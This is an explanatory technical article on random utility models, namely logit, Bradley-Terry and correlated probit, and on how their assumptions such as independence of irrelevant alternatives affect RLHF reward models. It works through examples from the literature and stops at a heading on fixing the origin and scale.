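# Correlated probit models of human preferences and their use as reward models

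## How choices are turned into a reward

A reward model is a statistical model that scores a language model's responses so that developers can train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Developers fit it to the choices of people who read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The usual method gives each response a single number and treats everything else that sways a person as independent from one response to the next. A correlated probit model instead treats a person's liking for all the responses as jointly Gaussian, so that liking one response may be evidence of liking another. Both are random utility models, which psychologists and economists have used for decades. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) asked what kind of choice data a developer needs to learn a correlated probit model, and how much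 of it.

### Random utility models

A random utility model starts from a person who has a utility for every option, meaning a number for how much they like it, and who picks the option with the highest. An observer sees the pick but never the utilities, and so treats them as random. In symbols, the utilities of $n$ options form a random vector $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$. When the person faces a set $R$ of these options, they choose

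$$I_R = \arg\max_{i \in R} X_i .$$

The distribution of $X$ determines the probability of every choice from any set of options that could be offered. With language models, an option is a response together with its prompt.

An analyst has to infer the distribution of $X$ from the sets that were offered and the choices made from them. Some of that distribution can't be recovered from any amount of this data. Adding the same amount to every utility changes no choice, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note that this holds even if the amount is random. Doubling every utility also changes no choice. Utilities therefore have no natural zero or unit, and every model in the family needs a convention for both.

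The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the idea in 1927, with normally distributed utilities. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the now-dominant formula from an axiom about choice probabilities, without using utilities. The economist Daniel McFadden then turned it into a working tool. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) traced his version to Luce, the economist Jacob Marschak and a practical problem about selecting highway routes.

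### The logit model

In the logit model, each utility is a fixed score plus an independent shock, $X_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, and every shock follows the Gumbel distribution, $P(\varepsilon_i \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. (Older papers call this distribution "double exponential", and McFadden called it "Weibull".) Its density is a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and it has a mean of about 0.58 and a variance of about 1.64. The Gumbel distribution is useful because it gives a very simple formula for the probability that a given option has the largest utility, though there is no prior psychological reason to choose it.

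Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley. Write each shock as $\varepsilon_i = -\ln Y_i$. If $\varepsilon_i$ is Gumbel, then $Y_i$ is an exponential variable with mean 1, the standard model of a random waiting time. The option with the largest $\mu_i - \ln Y_i$ is also the option with the smallest $Y_i / e^{\mu_i}$. The choice is therefore a race between alarm clocks: clock $i$ rings at a random time, at rate $v_i = e^{\mu_i}$, and the person picks the option whose clock rings first. The chance that clock $i$ wins is the chance that it rings at time $y$ while all the others are still silent, added up over every $y$:

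$$P(i \mid R) = \int_0^\infty v_i e^{-v_i y} \prod_{j \in R,\, j \neq i} e^{-v_j y}\, dy = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in R} v_j} = \frac{e^{\mu_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{\mu_j}} .$$

This is the softmax formula of machine learning. With only two options it reduces to

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu_i - \mu_j)}} ,$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 and long familiar from the ranking of sports teams.

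If responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. A person who is shown all three will pick A with probability 0.67, B with 0.24 and C with 0.09. A person who is shown only A and B will pick A with probability 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change these probabilities.

### From recorded choices to a trained language model

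Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the formula. A developer starts with a base model, typically a pretrained language model with some supervised fine-tuning, and samples pairs of responses from it for many prompts. Human annotators mark the response they prefer in each pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the Bradley-Terry model as the common way to convert these choices into scores. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the choices, but direct preference optimization, the best-known method of this kind, also uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

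The reward model itself is a neural network $r$ that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, which plays the part of $\mu$. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up, over all the recorded choices, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$L(r) = -\sum \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))}} .$$

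Suppose the network currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, so the formula gives A a 0.73 probability of being preferred. An annotator who prefers A adds $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss, and one who prefers B adds 1.31. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the formula gave to the option not chosen, so the first annotator's choice pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27 and the second's pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. Over many annotators, these effects balance when the predicted shares match the recorded ones. McFadden also noted that the logit model's log-likelihood is strictly concave, so a computer can find the single best fit efficiently. His result applies to scores that are linear in the parameters, so it does not carry over to a neural network.

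Reward-modelling datasets contain few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public chatbot arena where people vote between language models, which has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with an average of over 26,000 matches per model. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate $N$ separate scores. Reward modelling still works because the network computes scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar responses. This is different from the correlation that a correlated probit model adds. The network can give two near-identical responses the same score while the formula still treats one person's shocks for the two as unrelated.

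Next the developer trains the language model, or "policy", against the scores. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, write out the standard objective. Up to a constant that $\beta$ can absorb, the policy $\pi$ should minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) ,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has drifted from it. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response has the top score, including a response that has it only because the reward model is wrong.

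Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same response with the highest score. That seems right when a developer samples several responses and keeps the best. It is less clearly right under the penalised objective, which weighs reward against drift, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too.

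### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The softmax has a property that Luce took as his starting point. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), in Luce's sense, means that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are on offer. (Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name, in the theory of voting, is a different one.) The proof for the softmax takes two lines:

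$$\frac{P(i \mid R)}{P(j \mid R)} = \frac{e^{\mu_i} / \sum_{k \in R} e^{\mu_k}}{e^{\mu_j} / \sum_{k \in R} e^{\mu_k}}$$

$$= e^{\mu_i - \mu_j} .$$

The sum over the offered set cancels, and what remains does not depend on $R$. In the example above, A is 2.72 times as likely to be chosen as B whether or not C is offered. Luce also proved the converse. If choice probabilities have this property and none of them is 0 or 1, some set of scores reproduces them through a softmax.

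On a single fixed menu, the restriction does not limit which shares the model can fit, since an analyst can set each score to the logarithm of the option's observed share and reproduce the shares exactly. Once the menu changes, data can contradict the restriction, even if every menu is a pair, because it requires the odds to multiply. For example, if A beats B at odds of 2.72 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at 7.39 to 1.

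Yellott's argument for the softmax starts with someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the person is instead offered ten identical copies of each drink and takes one, the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. It does under the softmax, because every exponential in the fraction is multiplied by ten. Yellott proved that, among models with fixed scores and independent shocks from one common distribution, only those with Gumbel shocks keep the probability constant for every number of copies. With independent normal shocks, the favourite drink becomes more likely to be chosen as the copies multiply, because the largest of many normal draws varies less and less, so the fixed gap in scores increasingly determines the choice. The argument assumes that each of the ten identical cups gets its own shock, which is odd if the shock represents how much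 someone likes coffee.

Yellott proved that exact IIA requires the Gumbel distribution when utilities are fixed scores plus independent shocks of one common shape, and people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the logit the only random utility model with IIA, but that claim needs these conditions. If people choose only from pairs, other distributions also produce exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, though Yellott considers them "not at all appealing". The independence condition matters because adding the same random term to every utility in a logit model makes the utilities correlated and no longer Gumbel, but leaves every choice unchanged and so preserves IIA.

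An independent probit model, which replaces the Gumbel shocks with normal shocks of equal variance, breaks the ratio rule only slightly. Suppose three responses have independent utilities with variance 1 and means 1.41, 0 and 0. The strong response beats either weaker one with probability 0.841, or odds of 5.3 to 1. When all three are offered, it wins with probability 0.745 and each of the others wins with probability 0.127, a ratio of about 5.8. A logit model with the same pairwise odds would give the strong response a probability of 0.726. The two models are even closer on pairs, where Luce published a table in 1959 showing that their predictions are virtually identical.

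A model can therefore violate IIA and gain almost nothing. In an independent probit model, as in the logit, a person's utility for one response is independent of their utility for another. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that in the logit, a user's earlier choices do not change the average utility the model gives to a response the user has not yet judged. The same holds when Gaussian shocks replace the Gumbel ones, unless the shocks are correlated across responses.

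### Noise or taste

None of the formulas above settles what the shock is, and writers in this field have meant two quite different things by it.

The psychological tradition treats the randomness in choices as noise. Yellott imagines a subject who hears several tones on each trial and judges which seems loudest. Each tone has a true value for that subject, and a new random error disturbs it on every trial. Economists more often attribute the randomness to differences in taste. In a 2002 recollection in Access Magazine, McFadden derived choice probabilities from a distribution of tastes across people, with a tipping point where people switch from one alternative to another. On this reading, each person has settled preferences, and the randomness comes from which person the analyst observes.

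Writers on RLHF who explain the randomness in choices tend to attribute it to differences in taste. Xu and colleagues illustrate the logit model with dinner recipes. Each recipe has a nominal desirability that all diners share, plus a perturbation for the individual diner's idiosyncrasies. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues draw an annotator at random from a population and let that annotator's biases fully determine the choice. If the biases are independent and Gumbel-distributed, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. But in the paper's main text, they describe annotators who struggle to tell close responses apart, which is noise rather than differences in taste.

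If every annotator makes exactly one choice, the two readings imply the same probabilities, so data cannot distinguish them. The probabilities differ once the same person chooses twice. The table gives what the logit model implies under each reading; D, E, F and G are four further responses with equal scores.

| Question about one person | Fresh noise at every choice | Lasting taste |
|---|---|---|
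| Has preferred A (score 2) to B (score 1). Chance of the same answer next time | 0.73 | 1 |
| Has preferred D to E. Chance of preferring D to F | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Has preferred D to E. Chance of preferring F to G | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that pairwise choices among D, E and F go round in a circle | 1/4 | 0 |

The 2/3 is the third of people who like D best of the three, divided by the half who prefer D to E. So on the taste reading, even in a logit model, one choice can be used to help predict another if the two share a response. If they share none, as when one choice is between D and E and the other is between F and G, the model allows no inference from one to the other, however similar D and F are.

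Cherapanamjeri and colleagues claim that IIA collapses all human preferences into one universal utility function. This is accurate if the shocks are noise, because everyone then has the same scores and departs from them only by error. If the shocks are lasting differences in taste, people in a logit model share only the average scores, and each person's departures from them are independent across responses. A correlated probit model allows these departures to be correlated, but this helps predict what a particular person will like later only to the extent that the shocks are taste, since a momentary error does not carry over to the next choice. Real annotators' choices presumably reflect both, and a dataset with one comparison per person is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

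## What the assumption gets wrong about human preferences

The best-known objection to IIA comes from the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Debreu imagined someone choosing between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, then added a third option, the same symphony under a different conductor. Later writers replaced the music with transport. Blavatskyy (2024), for example, uses a car and two buses in *Debreu's choice model*.

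Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. A red bus, identical except for its color, starts running on the same route. The drivers should keep driving and the bus riders should split evenly between the two buses, giving shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But IIA requires the car and the blue bus to keep equal shares. The two buses also have equal shares because they differ only in color, so each option must get 1/3, which means a third of the drivers would switch to a bus.

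Independent shocks produce this result. Each commuter's liking for the red bus is drawn independently of their liking for the blue one, so the second bus gives every driver another chance to prefer a bus to driving. If Yellott had made ten copies of only the coffee, instead of every drink, a softmax with equal scores would have raised coffee's share from 1/3 to 10/12.

Xu and colleagues apply the objection to text. In their example, a language model guesses a person's favourite pet, and its possible responses are "dog", "cat" and "feline". If the responses have equal scores, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 when "cat" is the only alternative and 1/3 when "feline" is added. The problem is worse for text than for buses because almost any response has a great many paraphrases. With nine ways of saying "cat", the probability of "dog" would fall to 1/10.

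Lowering the scores of the two cat words doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a developer has equally many choices from the pair "dog" and "cat" and from the full set of three, and half the people choose "dog" each time. The best-fitting logit model gives "dog" a probability of 0.59 in the pair and 0.41 in the set of three, when both should be 0.5. More data of the same kind will not correct these errors.

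### How people can differ in a logit model

If the shocks are lasting tastes, people can still disagree widely under the "universal utility function" that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues see in IIA. In a logit model with equal scores for the three pet words, each of the six possible rankings belongs to a sixth of the population, which is as much disagreement as three options allow. The problem is that this disagreement has no pattern, unlike the disagreement in a population of dog people and cat people.

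| Share of people who... | Logit with equal scores | Half dog people, half cat people |
|---|---|---|
| prefer "dog" to "cat" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| choose "dog" from all three | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| rank "dog" between "cat" and "feline" | 1/3 | 0 |
| prefer "feline" to "dog", among those who prefer "cat" to "dog" | 2/3 | 1 |

In the logit population, a large group of people prefer cats to dogs but dogs to felines, or felines to dogs but dogs to cats. The logit population's 2/3 in the last row arises only because both comparisons include the response "dog".

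A population can break IIA even when each of its members obeys it, so a violation in pooled data doesn't show that anyone chose inconsistently. Suppose each person's choices follow a softmax with their own weights. Half the population are dog people, who give "dog" nine times the weight of each cat word, and half are cat people, who give each cat word nine times the weight of "dog". Then "dog" wins 50% of the time against "cat" alone and 44% of the time against both cat words, where IIA would require 33%. Xu and colleagues call an average of softmaxes over different types of people a soft choice model.

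"Universal utility" more fairly describes what the developer does after fitting the model, which is to keep the average scores, drop the shocks and train one policy for everyone. But that is a choice about how to use the model, and a developer could make the same choice with a correlated model.

### When the minority's answer scores higher

Xu and colleagues worked out what a standard reward model learns from a population of two types. Every message belongs to one of two groups, $M_1$ or $M_2$. People of type 1 give a utility of 1 to everything in $M_1$ and 0 to everything in $M_2$, and people of type 2 do the reverse. The paper's illustration is political commentary for conservatives and liberals. Someone who sees several messages from their preferred group picks one of them at random. If type 1 makes up a share $p_1$ of the population and the menu $R$ contains both groups, then each message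 $y$ from $M_1$ has the choice probability

$$P(y \mid R) = \frac{p_1}{|R \cap M_1|} ,$$

where the denominator counts the messages from $M_1$ on the menu.

Suppose 60% of people are type 1, and the menu has two messages from $M_1$ and one from $M_2$. Type 1 people split evenly between the two $M_1$ messages, which get shares of 0.3 each, while the $M_2$ message gets 0.4. The fitted softmax reproduces these shares exactly, so the $M_2$ message scores $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$ higher than the others. Training then pushes the policy towards the message that 60% of people like least. If the same people had chosen between one message from each group, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the $M_1$ message would have scored $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$ higher.

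The paper's general result covers menus that the base model writes. Each of the $m$ responses on a menu comes from $M_1$ with probability $\zeta$, and the reward model has one score for all of $M_1$ and another for all of $M_2$. With enough data, the minority's group gets the higher score whenever $p_1 < F(\zeta)$, where

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^m}{1 - \zeta^m - (1 - \zeta)^m} .$$

$F(\zeta)$ is the average proportion of $M_1$ responses on menus that contain both groups. Only these menus carry information about the gap between the two groups' scores. If the scores are equal, a softmax predicts that an $M_1$ response will win on a fraction $F(\zeta)$ of these menus. If $M_1$ responses win less often, the fitted softmax gives them a lower score than the other group.

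The table applies the formula to a few cases. Each entry is the share of the population that type 1 must exceed for its messages to score higher.

| Responses per query | Base model writes for type 1 60% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Very many | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With two responses per query, the threshold is always one half, so the majority wins. With $\zeta = 0.8$, a 60% majority exactly ties when there are three responses per query and loses when there are four. Oddly, with more than two responses, the more often the base model already writes what the majority wants, the larger that majority has to be to win.

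Xu and colleagues simulated this with a 60% majority and a base model that wrote messages for that majority 80% of the time. On average over a hundred runs, policies trained on pairs came to produce the majority's messages, while those trained on larger menus came to produce the minority's. Direct preference optimization failed in the same way.

The theorem goes further and has the policy's probability of producing anything from $M_1$ fall to zero. That extreme depends on the paper's objective, which multiplies the reward by the number of recorded choices, so the penalty for drifting from the base model fades as data accumulate. If the developer holds the penalty fixed, the best policy is

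$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta} ,$$

and the damage depends on $\beta$. Take the score gap of 0.29 from the menu of three and a base model that writes for the majority 80% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ that share falls only to 75%. At $\beta = 0.1$ it falls to 18%.

### Matching choice shares fails even on pairs

Some training methods aim for a language model whose responses reflect the range of preferences in the population. If 60% of people like one kind of message, the model should produce that kind 60% of the time. One such method, inclusive learning, does without a separate reward and puts the policy's own probabilities into the softmax. For a pair of messages, it fits

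$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_1) + \pi(y_2)} .$$

With a 60% majority for $M_1$, each message in $M_1$ should therefore be 1.5 times as probable as each message in $M_2$. If both groups have ten messages, $M_1$ gets 60% of the total, as intended. But if $M_2$ has a hundred, Xu and colleagues show that $M_1$ gets

$$\frac{15}{15 + 100} = 0.13 .$$

The pairwise choices in this example, 60 to 40 between groups and 50 to 50 within them, fit a logit perfectly. The error comes from assuming, as IIA permits, that the odds from pairs also hold on a menu of all 110 messages. A person choosing from that menu would still pick from $M_1$ with probability 0.6. The paper proves a similar failure for sequence likelihood calibration, a method that penalises the policy unless the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin.

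Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long responses, because an idea that takes a thousand words has far more paraphrases than one that takes ten. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Ordinary RLHF is less prone to this bias because its best policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score. The base model has already divided a message's probability among its paraphrases, so having more of them doesn't make the message more likely.

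### The experiment with simulated annotators

Xu and colleagues tested whether real reward models make the predicted mistake, using language models from 2023 and a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They report that other prompts gave similar results. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added some information about Oppenheimer. The researchers sampled 200 responses from each model and kept half for testing.

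GPT-4 also served as the annotator. For each query, the researchers told it with probability 0.7 to choose as someone who wanted to learn more, and with probability 0.3 as someone who wanted a concise answer. It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether it saw one response from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. This violates IIA, because a logit predicts that one of the three GPT-4 responses will be chosen 7/8 of the time if each has odds of 7 to 3 against the GPT-3.5 response.

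The reward model was PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, with a linear layer on top to produce the score. The researchers trained it on 800 queries, either all pairs or all sets of four, and tested it on 1,000 pairs. After training on pairs, it agreed with the simulated annotator on about 70% of the test pairs, roughly the same as always favouring GPT-4. After training on sets of four, it agreed on fewer than half and tended to give GPT-3.5's responses the higher scores.

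The two-type model explains the reversal. On the menus of three GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response, each GPT-4 response won about 23% of the time and the GPT-3.5 response won 30%. With two responses from each model, each GPT-4 response would have won 35% of the time and each GPT-3.5 response 15%, so the GPT-4 responses should have scored higher. The experiment shows that a neural reward model reproduces the mistake when menus contain more responses of one kind than the other and people care mainly about the kind of response. It does not show how often these conditions occur in practice, because the researchers arranged both.

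Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual method, which fits the reward model to pairwise choices. Their example of a setting where larger menus are common is a language model that suggests several replies to a human agent, who sends one to a customer. For such data, they suggest converting each choice into several pairwise ones, which they think might be more robust.

Whether this helps depends on what annotators record. If they record only their favourite, the natural way to convert that into pairwise comparisons is to count it as beating each of the others. On the menu with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a majority message then beats the minority message 0.3 of the time and loses to it 0.4 of the time, so the scores are as wrong as before. If annotators rank all three, the majority message wins 0.6 of the time and the mistake disappears.

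### Tests on human choices

Only people's choices from overlapping menus can show that they violate IIA. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) say that the empirical literature documents systematic violations of Luce's model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Benson, Kumar and Tomkins as finding that many datasets do not satisfy IIA.

A more recent test concerns judgements of similarity, which are related to preferences. In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) showed people a picture of a food and asked which of three or four others was most like it. In one survey, 207 people answered questions that the researchers had designed to provoke IIA violations. Each question had two versions that differed in a single option. One question offered a kiwi, a raspberry and either a strawberry or a pear. The kiwi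 did better when the third option was the strawberry, and the raspberry did better when it was the pear. The third fruit seems to have taken choices mainly from the fruit of its own colour, as in the example of the two buses.

The second survey used random menus, which are more like the data a developer would collect. For each of 100 target foods, the researchers drew four options at random and asked about all four and about every set of three. IIA failed here too. If IIA held, the probability of a mismatch this large would be about 0.00002 under a classical goodness-of-fit test, compared with 0.000015 in the designed survey. A Bayesian version of the test gave weaker evidence, at 0.0056 and 0.041.

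The violations of IIA were modest. Corrêa and colleagues fitted a model in which each menu shifts the options' scores at random, and the typical shift was 0.29 in the designed survey and 0.21 in the random one. A shift of 0.29 changes an option's odds by a factor of about 1.3, whereas adding the red bus should double the odds of the car against the blue bus. Simulated data that satisfied IIA gave a shift of only 0.05, so estimation error probably explains little of the effect.

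The cause of the violations is harder to establish. Corrêa and colleagues attribute them to context effects, meaning that the menu changes how similar two foods seem. The main alternative explanation is that the participants were a mixture of different kinds of people. To check, they compared how improbable each participant's answers were overall. They found a significant difference ($p = 0.03$), but it was no longer significant when they dropped one outlier among the 148 participants ($p = 0.27$).

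This check is weak. Suppose half the participants matched foods by colour and half by ingredients, and the two halves always chose different options. Every answer would then have a probability of one half, so all the participants would look equally typical and the check would not detect the difference between them. Even among people who all judge alike, the fruit result could arise without any context effect if a momentary error about the strawberry tends to come with a similar error about the raspberry.

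A correlated probit model can account for some violations of the assumption but not others, depending on their cause. In any random utility model, adding an option can make people choose an existing one less often, but never more often, because anyone who picks an option from the larger menu would also have picked it from the smaller one. No pattern of correlations can therefore reproduce the "attraction effect" that consumer researchers have reported since the 1980s, in which people choose an option more often when a clearly inferior version of it is added to the menu.

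General tests of IIA also need far more data than anyone is likely to have. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that any general test with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options. Intuitively, twenty options make over a million possible menus, and the violations could be anywhere among them. Passing a general test on a modest dataset is therefore weak evidence for IIA. A test that targets likely violations, such as those involving near-duplicates, should need much less data.

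The menus also have to be large enough, because choices between pairs can fit Luce's formula even when choices among three options do not. In Gul and colleagues' version of Debreu's example, with two buses and a train, each option can win half the time in every pair, and a logit with equal scores fits those pairs perfectly. Blavatskyy constructs a family of models that agree with Luce's formula on every pair but depart from it on menus of three.

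### Two conditions with one name

Critics of RLHF say both that it assumes IIA and that it violates IIA. Both claims can be right because "IIA" refers to two different conditions. Luce's condition is about choice probabilities when the menu changes. The voting theory condition applies to rules that turn many people's rankings into one collective decision, and it requires the decision between two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. RLHF is such a rule, since it turns many annotators' choices into one policy.

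Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* in which the voting condition fails with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green doesn't change anyone's preference between red and blue, but it gives red five more votes because everyone prefers red to green. Over all the pairwise contests, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red now ranks first. The paper relies on an earlier theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a Bradley-Terry reward model in effect ranks options by this total, known as the Borda count.

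The researchers then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, to name its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 synthetic pairwise comparisons from the five people's rankings, fitted a reward model to them and trained Gemma against it. Gemma almost always answered blue when the data covered only red and blue, but almost always answered red when the data also covered green. A rival method, which approximates a "maximal lottery" (the mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes), produced blue both times.

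Every comparison in this experiment was between two options, so pairwise data don't always protect a developer. They protect the majority in the two-type population of Xu and colleagues because the pairwise odds there multiply as Luce's condition requires. The odds in this experiment don't multiply that way. Red against blue is 2 to 3 and blue against green is 3 to 2, so a logit model would have red and green tie, but all five people prefer red to green. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best compromise puts red about 0.3 above blue and predicts that red will beat blue 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The reward model satisfies Luce's condition by construction, and forcing these data to fit it makes the final decision depend on green.

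A developer could defend red as the answer because it is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. That developer should also want red when green is absent, but RLHF gives blue in that case.

Red and green are next to each other in all five rankings, so green is in effect a slightly worse copy of red, much as one bus is a copy of the other. A model in which people who like red also tend to like green can closely match all three pairwise shares at once, and it gives blue the highest average utility.

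## How the correlated probit model works

The correlated probit model describes a population by the joint distribution of its members' utilities. With $n$ options, a person's utilities form a vector $X$, and the model assumes

$$X \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma) .$$

Here $\mu$ lists the $n$ mean utilities. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is an $n \times n$ table with each option's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of options elsewhere. The model allows any valid covariance matrix. If all the covariances are zero and all the variances are equal, it becomes the independent probit model, which behaves almost exactly like a logit.

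### Means, variances and covariances

The mean $\mu_i$ is how much people like option $i$ on average, and the variance $\Sigma_{ii}$ is how widely they differ about it. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted the model to a survey of sushi preferences, they found that sea urchin was very divisive, with a high variance in its utility. The covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ is positive if people who like option $i$ more than most also tend to like option $j$ more than most, and negative if they tend to like option $j$ less than most. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two options' standard deviations gives the correlation $\rho$, which lies between −1 and 1. In the same researchers' fit to Netflix ratings, the correlation was 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and its sequel, and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*.

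The utilities of different options are correlated when the options share attributes that people value differently. Suppose some people like detail in a response and others dislike it, and the weight on detail has a variance of 1 across people. The utilities of two detailed responses (detail = 1) then have a covariance of 1, and those of a detailed response and a terse one (detail = −1) have a covariance of −1. If each utility also includes an independent shock with a variance of 0.11, the correlation between the two detailed responses is 0.9. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, writes the general model as the sum of two parts, one with personal weights on measured attributes and one with correlated errors for unmeasured attributes.

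This flexibility requires many parameters. A logit has $n$ scores, while a correlated probit has $n$ means and $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries in $\Sigma$, for a total of $n(n+3)/2$ parameters. For 100 options, that is 5,150 parameters instead of 100.

### Choices between two options

A person prefers $i$ to $j$ when $X_i - X_j$ is positive. The difference between two jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, with mean $\mu_i - \mu_j$ and variance $\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}$, so

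$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left( \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}}} \right) ,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Suppose the utility of response A has a mean of 1 across people, the utility of response B has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. If the two utilities are independent, 76% of people prefer A. With a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 99%, because people who like A much less than average tend to like B much less than average too, so few of them prefer B. With a correlation of −0.9, it falls to 70%. A smaller gap in means and a higher correlation can also give 76%, so an analyst can't infer the correlation from this share alone.

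The formula is nearly a century old. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave it for a person who repeatedly judges which of two specimens of handwriting is better, or which of two weights is heavier. The law makes the gap between two scale values equal to

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12} \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2 r \sigma_1 \sigma_2} ,$$

where $x_{12}$ is the normal deviate for the observed share of judgements, $\Phi^{-1}(p_{1>2})$, the two $\sigma$'s are standard deviations and $r$ is a correlation. Solving for the share gives the formula above.

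Thurstone gave two possible causes of the correlation. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. A judge who finds one specimen unusually fine may think less of the one beside it, which makes the correlation negative. But he wrote that the scaling problem would be "insoluble" if every pair had its own correlation, and he went on to simpler cases. The simplest, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and makes the standard deviations equal, which gives the independent probit model. If the standard deviations differ, equal win rates can correspond to unequal gaps. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B equally often, although the gap between C and B is 1.5 times the gap between B and A.

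Thurstone started from physical stimuli, but the same law can describe what people like. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied it to preferences between nationalities, which he called "a rather severe test". Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, used a correlated model to study how commuters travelled to central Washington, D.C. Their model let commuters differ in how much they cared about the attributes of each way of travelling, and its predictions differed substantially from a logit model's. The commuters had three options, and Wise and Hausman judged that four or five would be "quite feasible".

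### Choices among three

A person picks option 1 out of three when $X_1 - X_2$ and $X_1 - X_3$ are both positive. These two differences are jointly Gaussian, with covariance $\Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12} - \Sigma_{13} + \Sigma_{23}$, so the probability of the choice is the share of a two-dimensional Gaussian that lies in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. In general a computer has to work this out numerically. If the three means are equal, though, there is an exact formula:

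$$P(1 \text{ from } \{1,2,3\}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi} ,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two differences. To see why, stretch the plane until the Gaussian becomes round. The quarter-plane turns into a wedge with an angle of $\pi/2 + \arcsin r$, and a round Gaussian centred on the wedge's tip gives it a probability proportional to that angle. With independent utilities of equal variance, $r$ is 1/2, and the formula gives 1/3, as it should.

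Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show all the rankings of three options on a plane. They subtract each person's average utility for the three options from each of that person's utilities, which makes every person a point on the plane. Three lines through the centre mark where people are indifferent between the two members of a pair, and divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. Each option is the favourite in two neighbouring slices. The population forms a Gaussian cloud on the plane, and the probability of a ranking is the share of the cloud in its slice. If the utilities are independent with equal means and variances, the cloud is round and centred, so each slice holds a sixth of it. Differences in means move the cloud off centre, and unequal variances or correlations stretch it into an ellipse.

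With $n$ options, the same reasoning leads to a Gaussian in $n-1$ dimensions, and the choice probabilities have no formula as simple as the softmax.

### Fixing the origin and the scale

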